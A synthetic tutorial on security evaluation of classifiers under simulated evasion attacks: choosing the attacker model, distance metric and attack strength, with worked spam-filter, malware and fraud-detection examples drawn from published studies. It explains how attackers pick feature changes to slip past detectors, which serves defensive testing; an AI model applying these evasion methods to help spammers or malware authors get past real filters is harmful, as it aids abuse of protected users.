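# Simulating adversarial attacks of a given strength in pattern classification: choosing the attack model, the distance and the strength values

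## Why a classifier facing an adversary is tested with simulated attacks

A pattern classifier is a program that sorts objects into classes by their measurable properties, or features. Some classifiers have to work against people who want them to fail. For example, spammers reword their emails to get past spam filters, and impostors present fake fingerprints to biometric scanners. Before such a classifier goes into service, its designer can test it by simulating attacks. The designer takes malicious samples, modifies each one up to a fixed limit, called the strength of the attack, and measures how many the classifier then lets through. The result depends on the strength, on how the designer measures a modification, and on what the designer assumes the attacker knows, so the designer has to choose these deliberately and report them with the result.

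### A spam filter and its errors

Spam filtering is the standard example, partly because a working filter can be very simple. The filter turns each email into a feature vector x = (x_1, …, x_n). In the plainest version every feature stands for one word, and x_i is 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. There are two classes, malicious (spam) and legitimate. A linear classifier attaches a weight w_i to each word, which a learning algorithm sets from labelled examples, and computes the score

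g(x) = Σ w_i x_i + w_0.

The filter labels an email malicious when the discriminant function g(x) is at or above zero, and legitimate otherwise. Typical spam words have positive weights, and words from ordinary correspondence have negative ones. The constant w_0 sets the decision threshold. The higher it is, the less spam vocabulary an email needs for the filter to label it malicious.

SpamAssassin, a long-established open-source spam filter, runs hundreds of yes-or-no tests on an email, such as whether it contains a typical spam word or a malformed header, and compares the weighted sum of the outcomes with a threshold (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010, *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*). Its developers start with weights produced by a learning algorithm, then adjust them by hand because they do not consider the learned weights reliable enough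 against spammers.

The filter's false negative (FN) rate is the share of malicious samples that it labels legitimate, and its false positive (FP) rate is the share of legitimate samples that it labels malicious. Moving the threshold lowers one rate but raises the other. Most users would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a real message, so designers focus mainly on performance when the FP rate is low.

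### What cross-validation measures

Designers usually estimate these error rates by cross-validation. They split a collection of labelled emails into k parts, train the filter on all parts but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been tested once. The average result is a reasonable estimate of future error rates if future emails follow the same distribution as the collected ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption. An adversary who adapts to the filter violates it by changing the distribution of malicious emails in ways that designers can't determine from the old data.

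A classifier facing an adversary is tested with simulated attacks because collected samples don't show how it will perform against attacks aimed at it. Biggio and colleagues give two reasons for this in their 2010 paper. First, the malicious samples in a collection may never have been modified to evade a classifier. The training data of a standard biometric system, for example, contain no fake fingerprints, so they can't be used to test how the system treats one. Second, where the samples do include attacks, as in spam filtering, the attackers aimed them at the filters running at the time. A new filter has different weights and different weak points, which no one has yet had a reason to look for.

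The experiments in the same paper illustrate how much ordinary testing can miss. The data came from TREC 2007, a public corpus of 75,419 real emails from April to July 2007. Biggio and colleagues trained text classifiers on the first 20,000 emails in chronological order and tested them on the next 20,000. They scored each classifier by the area under its ROC curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the FP rate as the threshold moves. They counted only the area at FP rates up to 10 per cent, so a perfect score is 0.1. A linear classifier trained by logistic regression scored 0.0994. Then a simulated attacker who knew the classifier exactly altered words in every spam email of the test set. Changing fewer than 20 words per email, out of a vocabulary of 20,000, lowered the score to 0.08, and with enough changes it fell to zero. I think the chronological split makes the contrast sharper,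 because the test emails already contained any new tricks that real spammers had adopted since the training period.

The clean score also gave no basis for choosing between candidate classifiers. Biggio and colleagues built ensembles by the random subspace method, which trains several classifiers on random subsets of the features and combines them. Ensembles of five and of twenty logistic regression classifiers both scored 0.0996 without an attack. Under attack, the ensembles of twenty did slightly better than a single classifier, while the ensembles of five did not. The margin was small, and the test used only one corpus.

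In *Evaluation of Classifiers*, Cárdenas and Baras (2006) criticized security researchers for borrowing their evaluation methods from fields without adversaries. They repeat a joke that Reuters-21578, a well-known collection of news stories, "never tried to evade your classifier". In their view, the designer should aim for good performance under the worst attack that a feasible attacker could mount, rather than good performance on average.

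The worst feasible attack is informative only if there is a limit on what the adversary can do, and the attack strength sets that limit. Without one, a spammer could replace the whole advertisement with a copy of a legitimate email, and every filter would pass it. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) addresses the same problem for an adversary that deletes features, since nothing would remain to classify if it could delete them all.

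A designer could also wait for real attacks and retrain the classifier on them, as has often happened in spam filtering and malware detection. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race and recommend a proactive one, in which the designer simulates likely attacks and prepares for them before deployment. They acknowledge that nobody can predict how many attacks will come or of which kinds, so their simulation is a what-if analysis. It estimates how well the classifier would perform under a given attack, but not how likely that attack is.

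### Evasion and poisoning

An attacker can interfere with a classifier at test time or during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies test samples but leaves the trained classifier unchanged, as when a spammer misspells "cheap" to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker manipulates the training data so that the learning algorithm produces a worse classifier. For example, a spammer might send emails designed to corrupt a filter that retrains itself on incoming mail. Older papers, including *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, call evasion attacks "exploratory" and poisoning attacks "causative".

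This distinction determines which data the designer must alter. To simulate evasion, the designer trains the classifier on the original training set and modifies only the malicious samples in the test set. The joint distribution of samples and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), where y is the class. Simulated evasion replaces p(x | malicious) in the test data and leaves the class proportions p(y), the legitimate samples and all the training data unchanged. Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption for every component that the attack does not affect, so even a careful simulation does not cover a change in how legitimate users write. The method described below concerns evasion.

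### One email under attack

Three definitions are enough to specify a simulated evasion attack. The attack function A(x) is the rule that turns a malicious sample x into the modified sample submitted to the classifier. The distance d(x, x') is a number for how much a modified sample x' differs from the original x. The value d_MAX is the attack strength, the largest modification that the simulated attacker may make in one run, so that every malicious sample satisfies

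d(x, A(x)) ≤ d_MAX.

For word features, the simplest distance is the number of features that differ, d(x, x') = Σ |x_i − x'_i|. Suppose a toy filter has six word features and w_0 = −1.0, and a spam email contains three of the six words.

| Word | Weight | In the email? |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | +2.0 | yes |
| meeting | −1.6 | no |
| pills | +1.5 | yes |
| winner | +1.0 | no |
| regards | −0.7 | no |
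| click | +0.4 | yes |

The score is 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 − 1.0 = 2.9, so the filter labels the email malicious. The spammer can misspell a word to hide it, which changes its feature from 1 to 0, or insert a new word, which changes a 0 to a 1. Suppose the spammer knows all the weights and A(x) makes the most damaging changes first. With d_MAX = 1, the spammer misspells "cheap", which lowers the score to 0.9, and the filter still stops the email. With d_MAX = 2, the spammer also inserts "meeting", the score becomes 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, and the email passes. No single change is enough, so the minimum evasion distance d_min(x), the smallest number of changes that gets this email labelled legitimate, is 2.

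A spammer with the same limit who guesses the weights badly might misspell "click" and insert "regards", which lowers the score only to 2.9 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 1.8. Changing "pills" as well would lower it to 0.3, so this spammer needs a fourth change. With the same email, the same filter and d_MAX = 2, one attack succeeds and the other fails. Attack strength limits how much the attacker may change, but how well the attacker uses that allowance depends on A(x). A report that gives d_MAX without describing A(x) is therefore an incomplete account of the test.

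These calculations were done in feature space, on the vectors that the classifier takes as input, but a spammer works in problem space, on the email itself. Modifying the vectors directly is reasonable for word features, because misspelling or inserting a word changes one known feature, and Biggio and colleagues do it for that reason. It is doubtful when one edit to the real object changes many features at once.

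A robustness curve, which some papers call a security evaluation curve, plots the classifier's performance on the modified test set against d_MAX. Its first point, at d_MAX = 0, is the ordinary test result.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of measuring robustness by counting features comes from work on spam filters and similar classifiers. Globerson and Roweis trained classifiers to lose as little as possible when an adversary sets as many as K features of each sample to zero. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the K features that contribute most to the correct decision. They trained on intact 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and tested on images with K = 0, 25, 50, ..., 150 pixels deleted. They were considering failing camera pixels as well as spam. Their adversary could only delete features, whereas a spammer can also add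 words.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, addressed linear filters that put most of their weight on a few highly indicative words. An attacker who can guess those words needs to change little else. They proposed spreading the weights more evenly, which forces the attacker to change more words but may reduce accuracy on unmodified email.

Between 2009 and 2014, a group at the University of Cagliari developed such counts into a general test procedure. *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) proposed a measure of how hard a classifier is to evade and tried it on spam filtering. In 2010, *Multiple classifier systems under attack* included an evaluation method still under development, and the longer study with the TREC emails let the attacker change up to n_MAX features. In the longer study,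 Biggio and colleagues claimed that nobody had yet proposed a practical way to evaluate robustness. This was slightly unfair to Globerson and Roweis, who had already tested their classifiers at a series of deletion levels. The 2014 framework extended the approach to biometric authentication and network intrusion detection. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) applied a similar framework to one widely used family of classifiers.

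Research on deep neural networks later made the same kind of test familiar under other names. Deep-learning researchers call the modified inputs adversarial examples. They usually write ε for the limit and call the set of all inputs x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε the ε-ball around x. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, covers this research together with the earlier work.

n_MAX, n_max, d_max, d_MAX, ε and the K of Globerson and Roweis are all upper bounds on the modification of a single sample. Their values are not interchangeable, because an n_MAX of 20 is a number of words, while an ε of 0.03 may be a fraction of a pixel's brightness range. In an example about digital watermarks, Cárdenas and Baras instead use D_a, a limit on the average modification across samples. Under such a limit, an attacker may change a few samples drastically as long as the others stay nearly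 intact.

### The order of the decisions

The designer first states the attack scenario: what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Cárdenas and Baras advise making few assumptions, since an attacker will start by violating them. The designer then chooses a distance to suit the scenario. It should reflect how much effort a modification takes this attacker or how much it reduces the malicious sample's effectiveness. Next, the designer builds the attack function, which may use only the knowledge the attacker has in the scenario, and chooses the values of d_MAX in the units of the distance. Running the attack at each value produces the robustness curve. Conclusions about the classifier drawn from this curve hold for attackers who fit the scenario and stay within the tested strengths.

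## Stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes

In their 2014 framework, Biggio and colleagues divide the attack scenario into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They assume that the attacker is rational and makes the best use of that knowledge and capability, so the attack strategy follows from these three parts. Each part has several items, and the designer should decide and record all of them, because the simulation code will implement a choice for each one even if nobody made it deliberately.

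### Goal

The attacker's goal is an objective function that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. It depends on the kind of security violation and on whether the attack targets a few particular samples or is indiscriminate. An integrity violation gets malicious samples past the classifier, an availability violation makes the classifier reject legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information, such as an enrolled client's fingerprint.

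A spammer who wants to get as much spam as possible delivered commits an indiscriminate integrity violation, and the false negative (FN) rate over all malicious samples measures the spammer's success directly. The FN rate is much less informative about a fraudster who needs one email to reach one accountant, because the fraudster can try many wordings and even an FN rate of 2 per cent may be enough. For a targeted attack like this, the designer learns more from the minimum evasion distance of the samples concerned than from an average over all malicious samples.

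### Knowledge and capability

Biggio and colleagues divide knowledge into five items: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces, the trained parameters, and any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to test emails the attacker sends. Some items make others redundant. For example, an attacker who knows the features and weights of a linear filter can compute g(x) for any email, so they gain nothing from the training data or feedback. The designer should assume as little secrecy as is realistic. For example, anyone can read the source code of an open-source filter.

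Capability has four items:

- whether the attacker can influence the training data, the test data or both
- whether the attack changes the proportions of the two classes, and by how much
- how many samples of each class the attacker controls
- which features the attacker can change, and how far

The attack strength d_MAX belongs to the last item, so it has no meaning until the designer has settled the others.

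A list of permitted changes can also omit the change that attackers eventually make. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues report that spammers began putting their text into attached images in 2006, where text filters could not analyze it. A limit on the number of altered words does not cover this change. Image spam later declined, perhaps partly because the images took more time to produce and more bandwidth to send.

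### From the scenario to a data model

The strategy specifies how the class proportions change, what fraction of each class the attack affects, and how it alters the features. Biggio and colleagues turn these into a probability model of the data. Let Y be the class, X the feature vector, and A a yes-or-no variable that is true (T) if the attacker has modified the sample and false (F) otherwise. This A is different from the attack function A(x). The model is

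p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A).

Samples within a class are therefore a mixture of modified and unmodified ones:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) p(A = F | Y).

The unmodified samples keep the distribution of the collected data. The distribution of the modified samples usually has no formula, so the designer applies A(x) to the collected malicious samples and uses the results as the empirical distribution.

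Changing p(Y) alone does not affect the FN or FP rate, because each rate is computed within one class. If a spammer sends twice as many emails of the same kind, twice as many get through, but the FN rate stays the same. The class proportions matter more in poisoning. In their network intrusion example, Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who injects malicious packets into training data that should contain only legitimate traffic, so p(Y = malicious) in the training set equals the injected share. They let this share rise to one half, arguing that no attacker would realistically control the majority.

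### If only a fifth of the malicious samples are attacks

Evasion tests commonly modify every malicious sample, which sets p(A = T | malicious) to 1. This is an assumption about the world, since many spammers may never adapt to a particular filter. If q is the share of malicious samples that the attacker modifies, the mixture gives

FN(q) = q × FN_attacked + (1 − q) × FN_clean.

Suppose a filter misses 5 per cent of unmodified spam and 90 per cent of modified spam. If all spammers attack, its FN rate is 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the spam is modified, the rate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22 per cent. The designer can calculate this from the rates for modified and unmodified spam without running the simulation again.

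The share of spam that is modified, q, can change which classifier looks better. Suppose a second filter misses 8 per cent of unmodified spam but only 60 per cent of modified spam. At q = 0.2 its FN rate is 18.4 per cent, so it beats the first filter. When less than about 9 per cent of spam is modified, the first filter is better.

The same arithmetic applies to the area under the ROC curve, because the legitimate emails alone determine the threshold for each FP rate. In the 2010 TREC experiment, logistic regression scored 0.0994 without an attack and zero under a strong enough one. If the strong attack affected a random fifth of the spam, the score would be 0.8 × 0.0994, or about 0.08. The classifier also scored roughly 0.08 when the attacker changed fewer than 20 words in every spam email. A strong attack by a few spammers and a weaker one by all of them can therefore produce the same score.

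The formula assumes that attackers choose the emails to modify at random. A spammer who first tests each email and rewrites only the blocked ones would do slightly better. In the first example, the FN rate would be 22.9 per cent instead of 22 if rewriting never makes an email easier to catch.

### The spam scenario in full

The spam scenario of Biggio and colleagues fills in every item.

| Item | Assumption in the spam scenario |
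|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise the share of spam labelled legitimate (indiscriminate integrity violation) |
| Features, kind of decision function, parameters | All known, including every weight and the threshold |
| Training data, feedback | Not relevant, since they would add nothing |
| Data within reach | Test data only |
| Class proportions | Same as in the collected data |
| Samples modified | Every spam email in the test set, no legitimate ones |
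| Permitted changes | Insert or obfuscate any word, up to n_max words per email |
| Distribution of modified spam | The test spam after A(x) has altered it |

The attack function follows from these entries. For a linear filter with binary word features, it is

A(x) = argmin over x' of Σ w_i x'_i, subject to Σ |x'_i − x_i| ≤ n_max.

The constant w_0 drops out because the attacker cannot change it. Biggio and colleagues repeat the test for increasing values of n_max to obtain the robustness curve.

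The scenario also assumes that the filter doesn't change. Writing "che4p" for "cheap" turns a feature off only as long as the filter has no feature for "che4p", and the next retraining may add one. The result therefore applies to the filter as trained and may not hold after retraining.

### Constraints that a distance cannot express

A limit on distance treats every vector within the limit as equally available to the attacker. This is nearly true of words in an email, but much less true of programs, network traffic or financial records.

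Attackers can increase the values of some features but not decrease them. Android malware detectors mostly use binary features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code, whereas changing a 1 to a 0 may remove something the malware needs (*REPLICANT*, 2026). According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), padding a program with useless sections or system calls can alter almost any feature that a detector reads from its file.

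The toy spam filter from the previous section shows how much the permitted changes matter. It gave the example email a score of 2.9, and a spammer who could both insert and misspell words could evade it with two changes. If the spammer can only insert words, adding the two with negative weights lowers the score to 2.9 − 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.6. No other insertion lowers it further, so the email never passes, however large d_MAX is.

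Other features depend on each other. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, use loan records in which the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L r (1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment should be $298.93. Network traffic has similar dependencies. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that packet counts limit byte counts, so changing each feature separately can result in traffic records that no real connection produces.

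Classifiers often represent a category by one-hot encoding, with a 1 in the position for the actual value and a 0 in the position for every other possible value. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that a valid switch from one category to another changes exactly two positions. If the distance counts changed positions and d_MAX is 1, the attacker can't switch categories, but the limit still allows invalid records with two categories or none.

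The attacker may also be unable to change some features. For example, a loan applicant can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's records. The designer can write all these rules as a set F(x) of vectors that the attacker could reach from x, and require A(x) to lie in F(x) as well as within distance d_MAX of x. The requirement that the modified object still serve its malicious purpose is especially hard to encode this way.

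### Real objects and their feature vectors

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, start from the object itself. A feature mapping φ turns an object z, such as an app, into the vector x = φ(z). For software, there is usually no way to run the mapping backwards and obtain a working program from a chosen vector. The attacker has to apply a sequence of transformations T to the program and see which vector results. Pierazzi and colleagues require the designer of such an attack to specify four things:

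- *Available transformations:* what the attacker can do to the object automatically, for example add code but not remove it.
- *Preserved semantics:* what the modified object must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
- *Plausibility:* whether the object would look genuine to a person inspecting it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing:* whether the changes survive steps that involve no machine learning, such as a tool that strips unused code.

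Meeting these requirements usually changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. For example, adding one function call to an app may require importing other code, which brings its own features. If the attacker aims for the vector x + δ, the real object has the vector x + δ + η, where η is the change in these side-effect features. These extra changes may help or hinder the evasion, and they count towards the distance, so an attack planned with five feature changes may need twenty.

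Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding feature constraints. The converse holds if the attacker can transform objects to produce any permitted feature change exactly, which is roughly true of image pixels but seldom of software. Feature-space tests are therefore more conclusive when the classifier passes. If no permitted vector evades the classifier, no real object will, but an evading vector does not prove that a real attack exists.

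In practice, even a pass is less certain than the theorem suggests, because the permitted set must include everything a real attacker can do and the search must find the best vector in it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a malware classifier trained to resist feature-space attacks. The training did not protect it against an attack on real programs, even with four times the budget, because the real attack changed samples in directions that the feature-space attacks had not explored.

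### How many simulated attacks could be real

Recent measurements differ widely, depending on the data and on what counts as realisable. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks on malicious records from NSL-KDD, an old network intrusion dataset, and found that up to 80.3 per cent of the modified records broke protocol rules. They also found that attacks that alter every feature suit such data less well than one that alters only a few. The rules require only that fields be consistent with one another, so a record that passes may still be impossible to produce.

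*FraudBench* shows why counting invalid records is not enough. Zeng and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on loan records and on online payments (the IEEE-CIS dataset), changing each scaled feature by at most 0.1 in every attack. They counted valid flips, which are altered records that changed the prediction and still obeyed the coded rules. They also measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the others. The figures are averages over three runs.

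| Attack | Loans: valid flips | Loans: PR-AUC | Payments: valid flips | Payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| Unconstrained, invalid records discarded | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0.0 | 0.433 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Also changes only fields within the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

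On the loan data, only about 0.1 per cent of the unconstrained attack's successes were valid. An attack constrained to follow the rules from the start found thousands of valid flips and did as much damage as the unconstrained one. A designer who ran only the unconstrained attack and discarded its invalid records would therefore wrongly conclude that the model was almost unaffected.

Restricting the attacker to certain fields raised the number of valid flips on the loan data from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. Zeng and colleagues report that 73.2 per cent of the flips were valid before the restriction, which implies about 2,830 flips in total. The restriction hardly changed that total, but it stopped the attack from altering fields where it had been breaking rules. On the payment data, the restriction lowered the number of valid flips because the model relied largely on fields that the attacker couldn't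 change.

These counts include flips, or changed predictions, in either direction, so some of them would be of no use to a fraudster. The rules also allow a borrower to ask for a different amount, even if the borrower would no longer want that loan.

For Android malware, researchers can test whether modified apps still work by running them. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of apps on a real phone before and after modification. The published code of Pierazzi and colleagues produced only four apps from 100 attempts against Drebin, a linear detector, and none of the four worked. After one repair to the code, all 100 apps could be installed, but none of the 50 tested ran properly. After a second repair, 32 of 50 kept their original behaviour according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text. Earlier studies had often checked only that an app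 could be installed and started. That check would have exposed the failures before the second repair, but not the changes in behaviour that remained after it.

Reported success rates are inflated when they count apps that the attack has broken. A rival attack, AdvDroidZero, evaded Drebin with 84 per cent of its apps, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48 per cent both evaded it and still worked. Their own attack preserved the behaviour of 46 apps out of 50. It performed best in a test that they designed themselves, although they did repair a competitor's code before comparing it.

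The same experiments measure the side-effect features. Against Drebin, the repaired attack of Pierazzi and colleagues was expected to change 5.0 features per app on average but changed 20.7. The attack by Scano and colleagues changed 1.0, the same as a pure feature-space attack. A feature-space test can therefore give the right number of changes for a skilled attacker but far too low a number for a clumsy one.

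When modified objects are impractical to build, the designer should include the known rules in A(x), as in the last two rows of the table, and describe the result as a feature-space result. For network traffic, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) presents unconstrained evasion as a weakness of the model, not as proof that such traffic could exist. A malware detection competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has separate tracks for feature-space and problem-space attacks.

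### Perfect or realistic knowledge

Pierazzi and colleagues assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, and a designer can rarely show that a secret will be kept for as long as the classifier is in use. Assuming perfect knowledge also covers attackers who know less, because if A(x) is the best possible attack under the stated limits, they can do no better with the same goal and capability.

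The objection is that such an attacker may not exist. Nassiri and colleagues cite criticism by Apruzzese and colleagues that many evaluations of intrusion detectors make unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. A designer who assumes the attacker knows every weight may give up accuracy on ordinary samples to stop attacks that nobody can carry out. In the toy example, the result at d_MAX = 2 depended only on what the attacker was assumed to know.

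The experiments of Scano and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows less about the detector needs many more changes but succeeds only slightly less often. With full knowledge of the detector, their attack always evaded Drebin. Without that knowledge, but with ten queries to the detector per app, it still succeeded for 94 per cent of apps from the same collection, counting apps that the changes may have broken. The attack with full knowledge modified 8.6 components per app on average, compared with 337 for the attack with queries. This comparison is rough, because the averages cover different sets of detectors and the attack with queries was allowed more changes. Even so, an attacker who lacks the weights may be harmless at a small d_MAX but nearly as dangerous as a fully informed one at a large d_MAX.

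Perfect knowledge is therefore the better starting point. If the classifier withstands a fully informed attacker at every strength that matters, the designer can skip attackers who know less. If it fails, a second scenario with less knowledge shows whether keeping the parameters secret or limiting queries would help. That scenario should specify all five items of knowledge, because the usual label "black-box" leaves unclear whether the attacker can query the classifier, and how often.

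## Choosing the distance that measures a modification

The designer first has to decide whether the distance d(x, x') measures the attacker's effort, the damage the modification does to the malicious sample, or how visible the change is to a person.

Different distances can rank the same two changes differently. Suppose a spammer registers a new web domain for the link in an email. This takes money and time, but the link works as before and the recipient sees nothing odd. Misspelling every sales word takes almost no money or time, but it looks suspicious and puts some buyers off. The new domain is the larger modification if the distance measures effort, but the misspelling is larger if it measures visibility or lost sales.

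The best distance measures whatever limits the attacker. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that for tabular data, such as payment and loan records, this is cost and not visibility. Their example is a fraud detector that uses only the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. It makes little sense to ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, and a fraudster would rather get a payment of $2,000 through than one of $200, even if that is a larger change. Visibility is a more plausible limit for photographs that people will also look at. Loss of function is the hardest of these limits to express as a distance, because function is often lost all at once. For example, a small edit that removes the link from a phishing email makes it useless. Such requirements are better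 handled by restricting which changes are permitted.

### Five distances and the attackers they describe

Write δ_i = x'_i − x_i for the change in feature i. Five distances cover most published tests.

| Distance | Formula | Attacker it describes | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | number of features with δ_i ≠ 0 | Pays for each altered feature, however large the change | Hiding or inserting words in spam |
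| ℓ1 | Σ \|δ_i\| | Pays for each unit of change, in any feature | Adding keywords to a PDF file when the detector counts them |
| ℓ2 | √(Σ δ_i²) | Pays disproportionately for large changes to single features | Blurring a scanned digit slightly |
| ℓ∞ | max \|δ_i\| | May alter every feature, each by a limited amount | Shifting the brightness of every pixel in a photograph |
| Cost-weighted | Σ c_i \|δ_i\| | Pays a different price c_i for each feature | Changing the device, email address or card behind a payment |

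For the change δ = (3, −4, 0, 0), the Hamming distance is 2, ℓ1 is 7, ℓ2 is 5 and ℓ∞ is 4. The last three are ℓp norms, defined by ||δ||_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit when p goes to infinity. Many papers write ℓ0 for the Hamming distance, although it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it the same.

With yes-or-no features, every |δ_i| is 0 or 1, so the Hamming and ℓ1 distances are equal and ℓ2 is their square root. All three therefore allow the same attacks, as long as the designer converts d_MAX from one distance to another. The ℓ∞ distance is useless here because a limit below 1 forbids every change, while a limit of 1 allows the attacker to rewrite the whole email. When the features are counts, the Hamming and ℓ1 distances differ. For example, adding the same keyword 50 times to a PDF file is a change of 1 in Hamming distance and 50 in ℓ1.

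### The minimum evasion distance of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, an exact formula shows how much depends on the distance. Assume that the features are real numbers and that the attacker can change them without bound. A modification δ changes the score of a malicious sample x to

g(x + δ) = g(x) + Σ w_i δ_i.

To reach the decision boundary, the attacker has to lower the score by g(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a modification of a given size can do:

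|Σ w_i δ_i| ≤ ||w||_q ||δ||_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Every modification that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies ||δ||_p ≥ |g(x)| / ||w||_q. The attacker can also achieve this minimum:

- In ℓ1, by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight.
- In ℓ2, by changing each feature in proportion to its weight, with δ = −g(x) w / ||w||_2².
- In ℓ∞, by moving every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score.

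The minimum evasion distance is therefore

d_min(x) = |g(x)| / ||w||_q.

Strictly, a sample on the boundary still counts as malicious, so the attacker must go very slightly further. The norm ||w||_q is called the dual of ||δ||_p. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Classifiers A and B both give a malicious sample the score g(x) = 4. A has the weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and B has the weights (2, 2, 2, 2).

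| Distance | Norm of the weights | A: norm | A: d_min | B: norm | B: d_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |

Classifier B is twice as robust as A in ℓ1, equally robust in ℓ2, and half as robust in ℓ∞. The classifiers and the sample are the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the choice of distance. ℓ1 limits the total change, and an attacker can shift A's score by four points per unit of change but B's by only two. ℓ∞ limits the change to each feature, so an attacker can change all four features a little, which affects B's score through all four weights but A's through only one.

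In Hamming distance, d_min is 1 for both classifiers, because moving a single feature far enough is enough to evade either one. A limit on the number of changed features therefore barely constrains an attack on real-valued features unless the designer also limits how far each feature can move.

When the attacker has less freedom than the formula assumes, the formula gives only a lower bound on the minimum distance. The toy spam filter gave the email a score of 2.9, and the filter's largest weight was 2.0, so the formula gives an ℓ1 distance of 2.9/2.0 = 1.45. The spammer has to change whole words, and the true minimum was 2.

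For the cost-weighted distance, the same argument gives

d_min(x) = |g(x)| / max(|w_i| / c_i).

The attacker looks for the feature with the most weight per unit of distance. If changing the first feature by one unit adds 10 to the distance and changing any other feature by one unit adds 1, evading A takes a distance of 10 and evading B takes a distance of 2. A feature can safely carry more weight when changing it adds more to the distance.

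### Sparse attacks, dense attacks and the choice of regulariser

The formula also suggests training for a given attacker by keeping the dual norm of the weights small. Demontis, Russu and colleagues studied this for sparse and dense attacks in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). Sparse attacks are limited in ℓ1 and typically change a few features a lot, while dense attacks are limited in ℓ2 and make small changes to many features.

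They worked with support vector machines (SVMs), which learn a linear classifier by minimising a loss on the training samples plus a penalty on the weights, called a regulariser. Let y_i be +1 for a malicious training sample and −1 for a legitimate one. Demontis and colleagues rely on a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that connects the penalty to an adversary. Suppose an adversary makes the worst possible changes u_i to the training samples, subject to Σ ||u_i||_p ≤ c. Under mild conditions, minimising the loss on these altered samples gives the same classifier as leaving the samples alone and minimising

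c ||w||_q + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i)).

The best penalty against sparse attacks is therefore ||w||_∞, the largest absolute weight. Against dense attacks it is ||w||_2, as in the standard SVM, and against ℓ∞ attacks it is ||w||_1. The constant c limits the total change over all training samples, whereas d_MAX limits the change to each one. The theorem supports the choice of norm but does not determine how strongly to penalise the weights for a given d_MAX.

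Penalising the largest weight makes the weights more equal in size, as in classifier B. This confirms the earlier advice of Kolcz and Teo to spread the weights evenly, but only for attackers limited by the total change. It also leaves few weights at zero, so the classifier has to compute nearly every feature, which is a drawback on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, the octagonal regulariser (1 − ρ)||w||_1 + ρ||w||_∞, where a lower ρ gives more zero weights and less security.

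They compared SVMs with five regularisers: these two, the standard one, ||w||_1 alone, and the elastic net, which mixes ||w||_1 with the square of ||w||_2. For each dataset they drew 500 malicious and 500 legitimate samples, trained on half of them, and averaged the results of five repetitions. The spam data were TREC 2007 emails with 200 yes-or-no word features. The malware data were PDF files with counts of 114 keywords. The simulated attacker knew the classifier exactly and could add or remove any of the words in an email, but could only add keywords to a PDF, because removing them might break the file.

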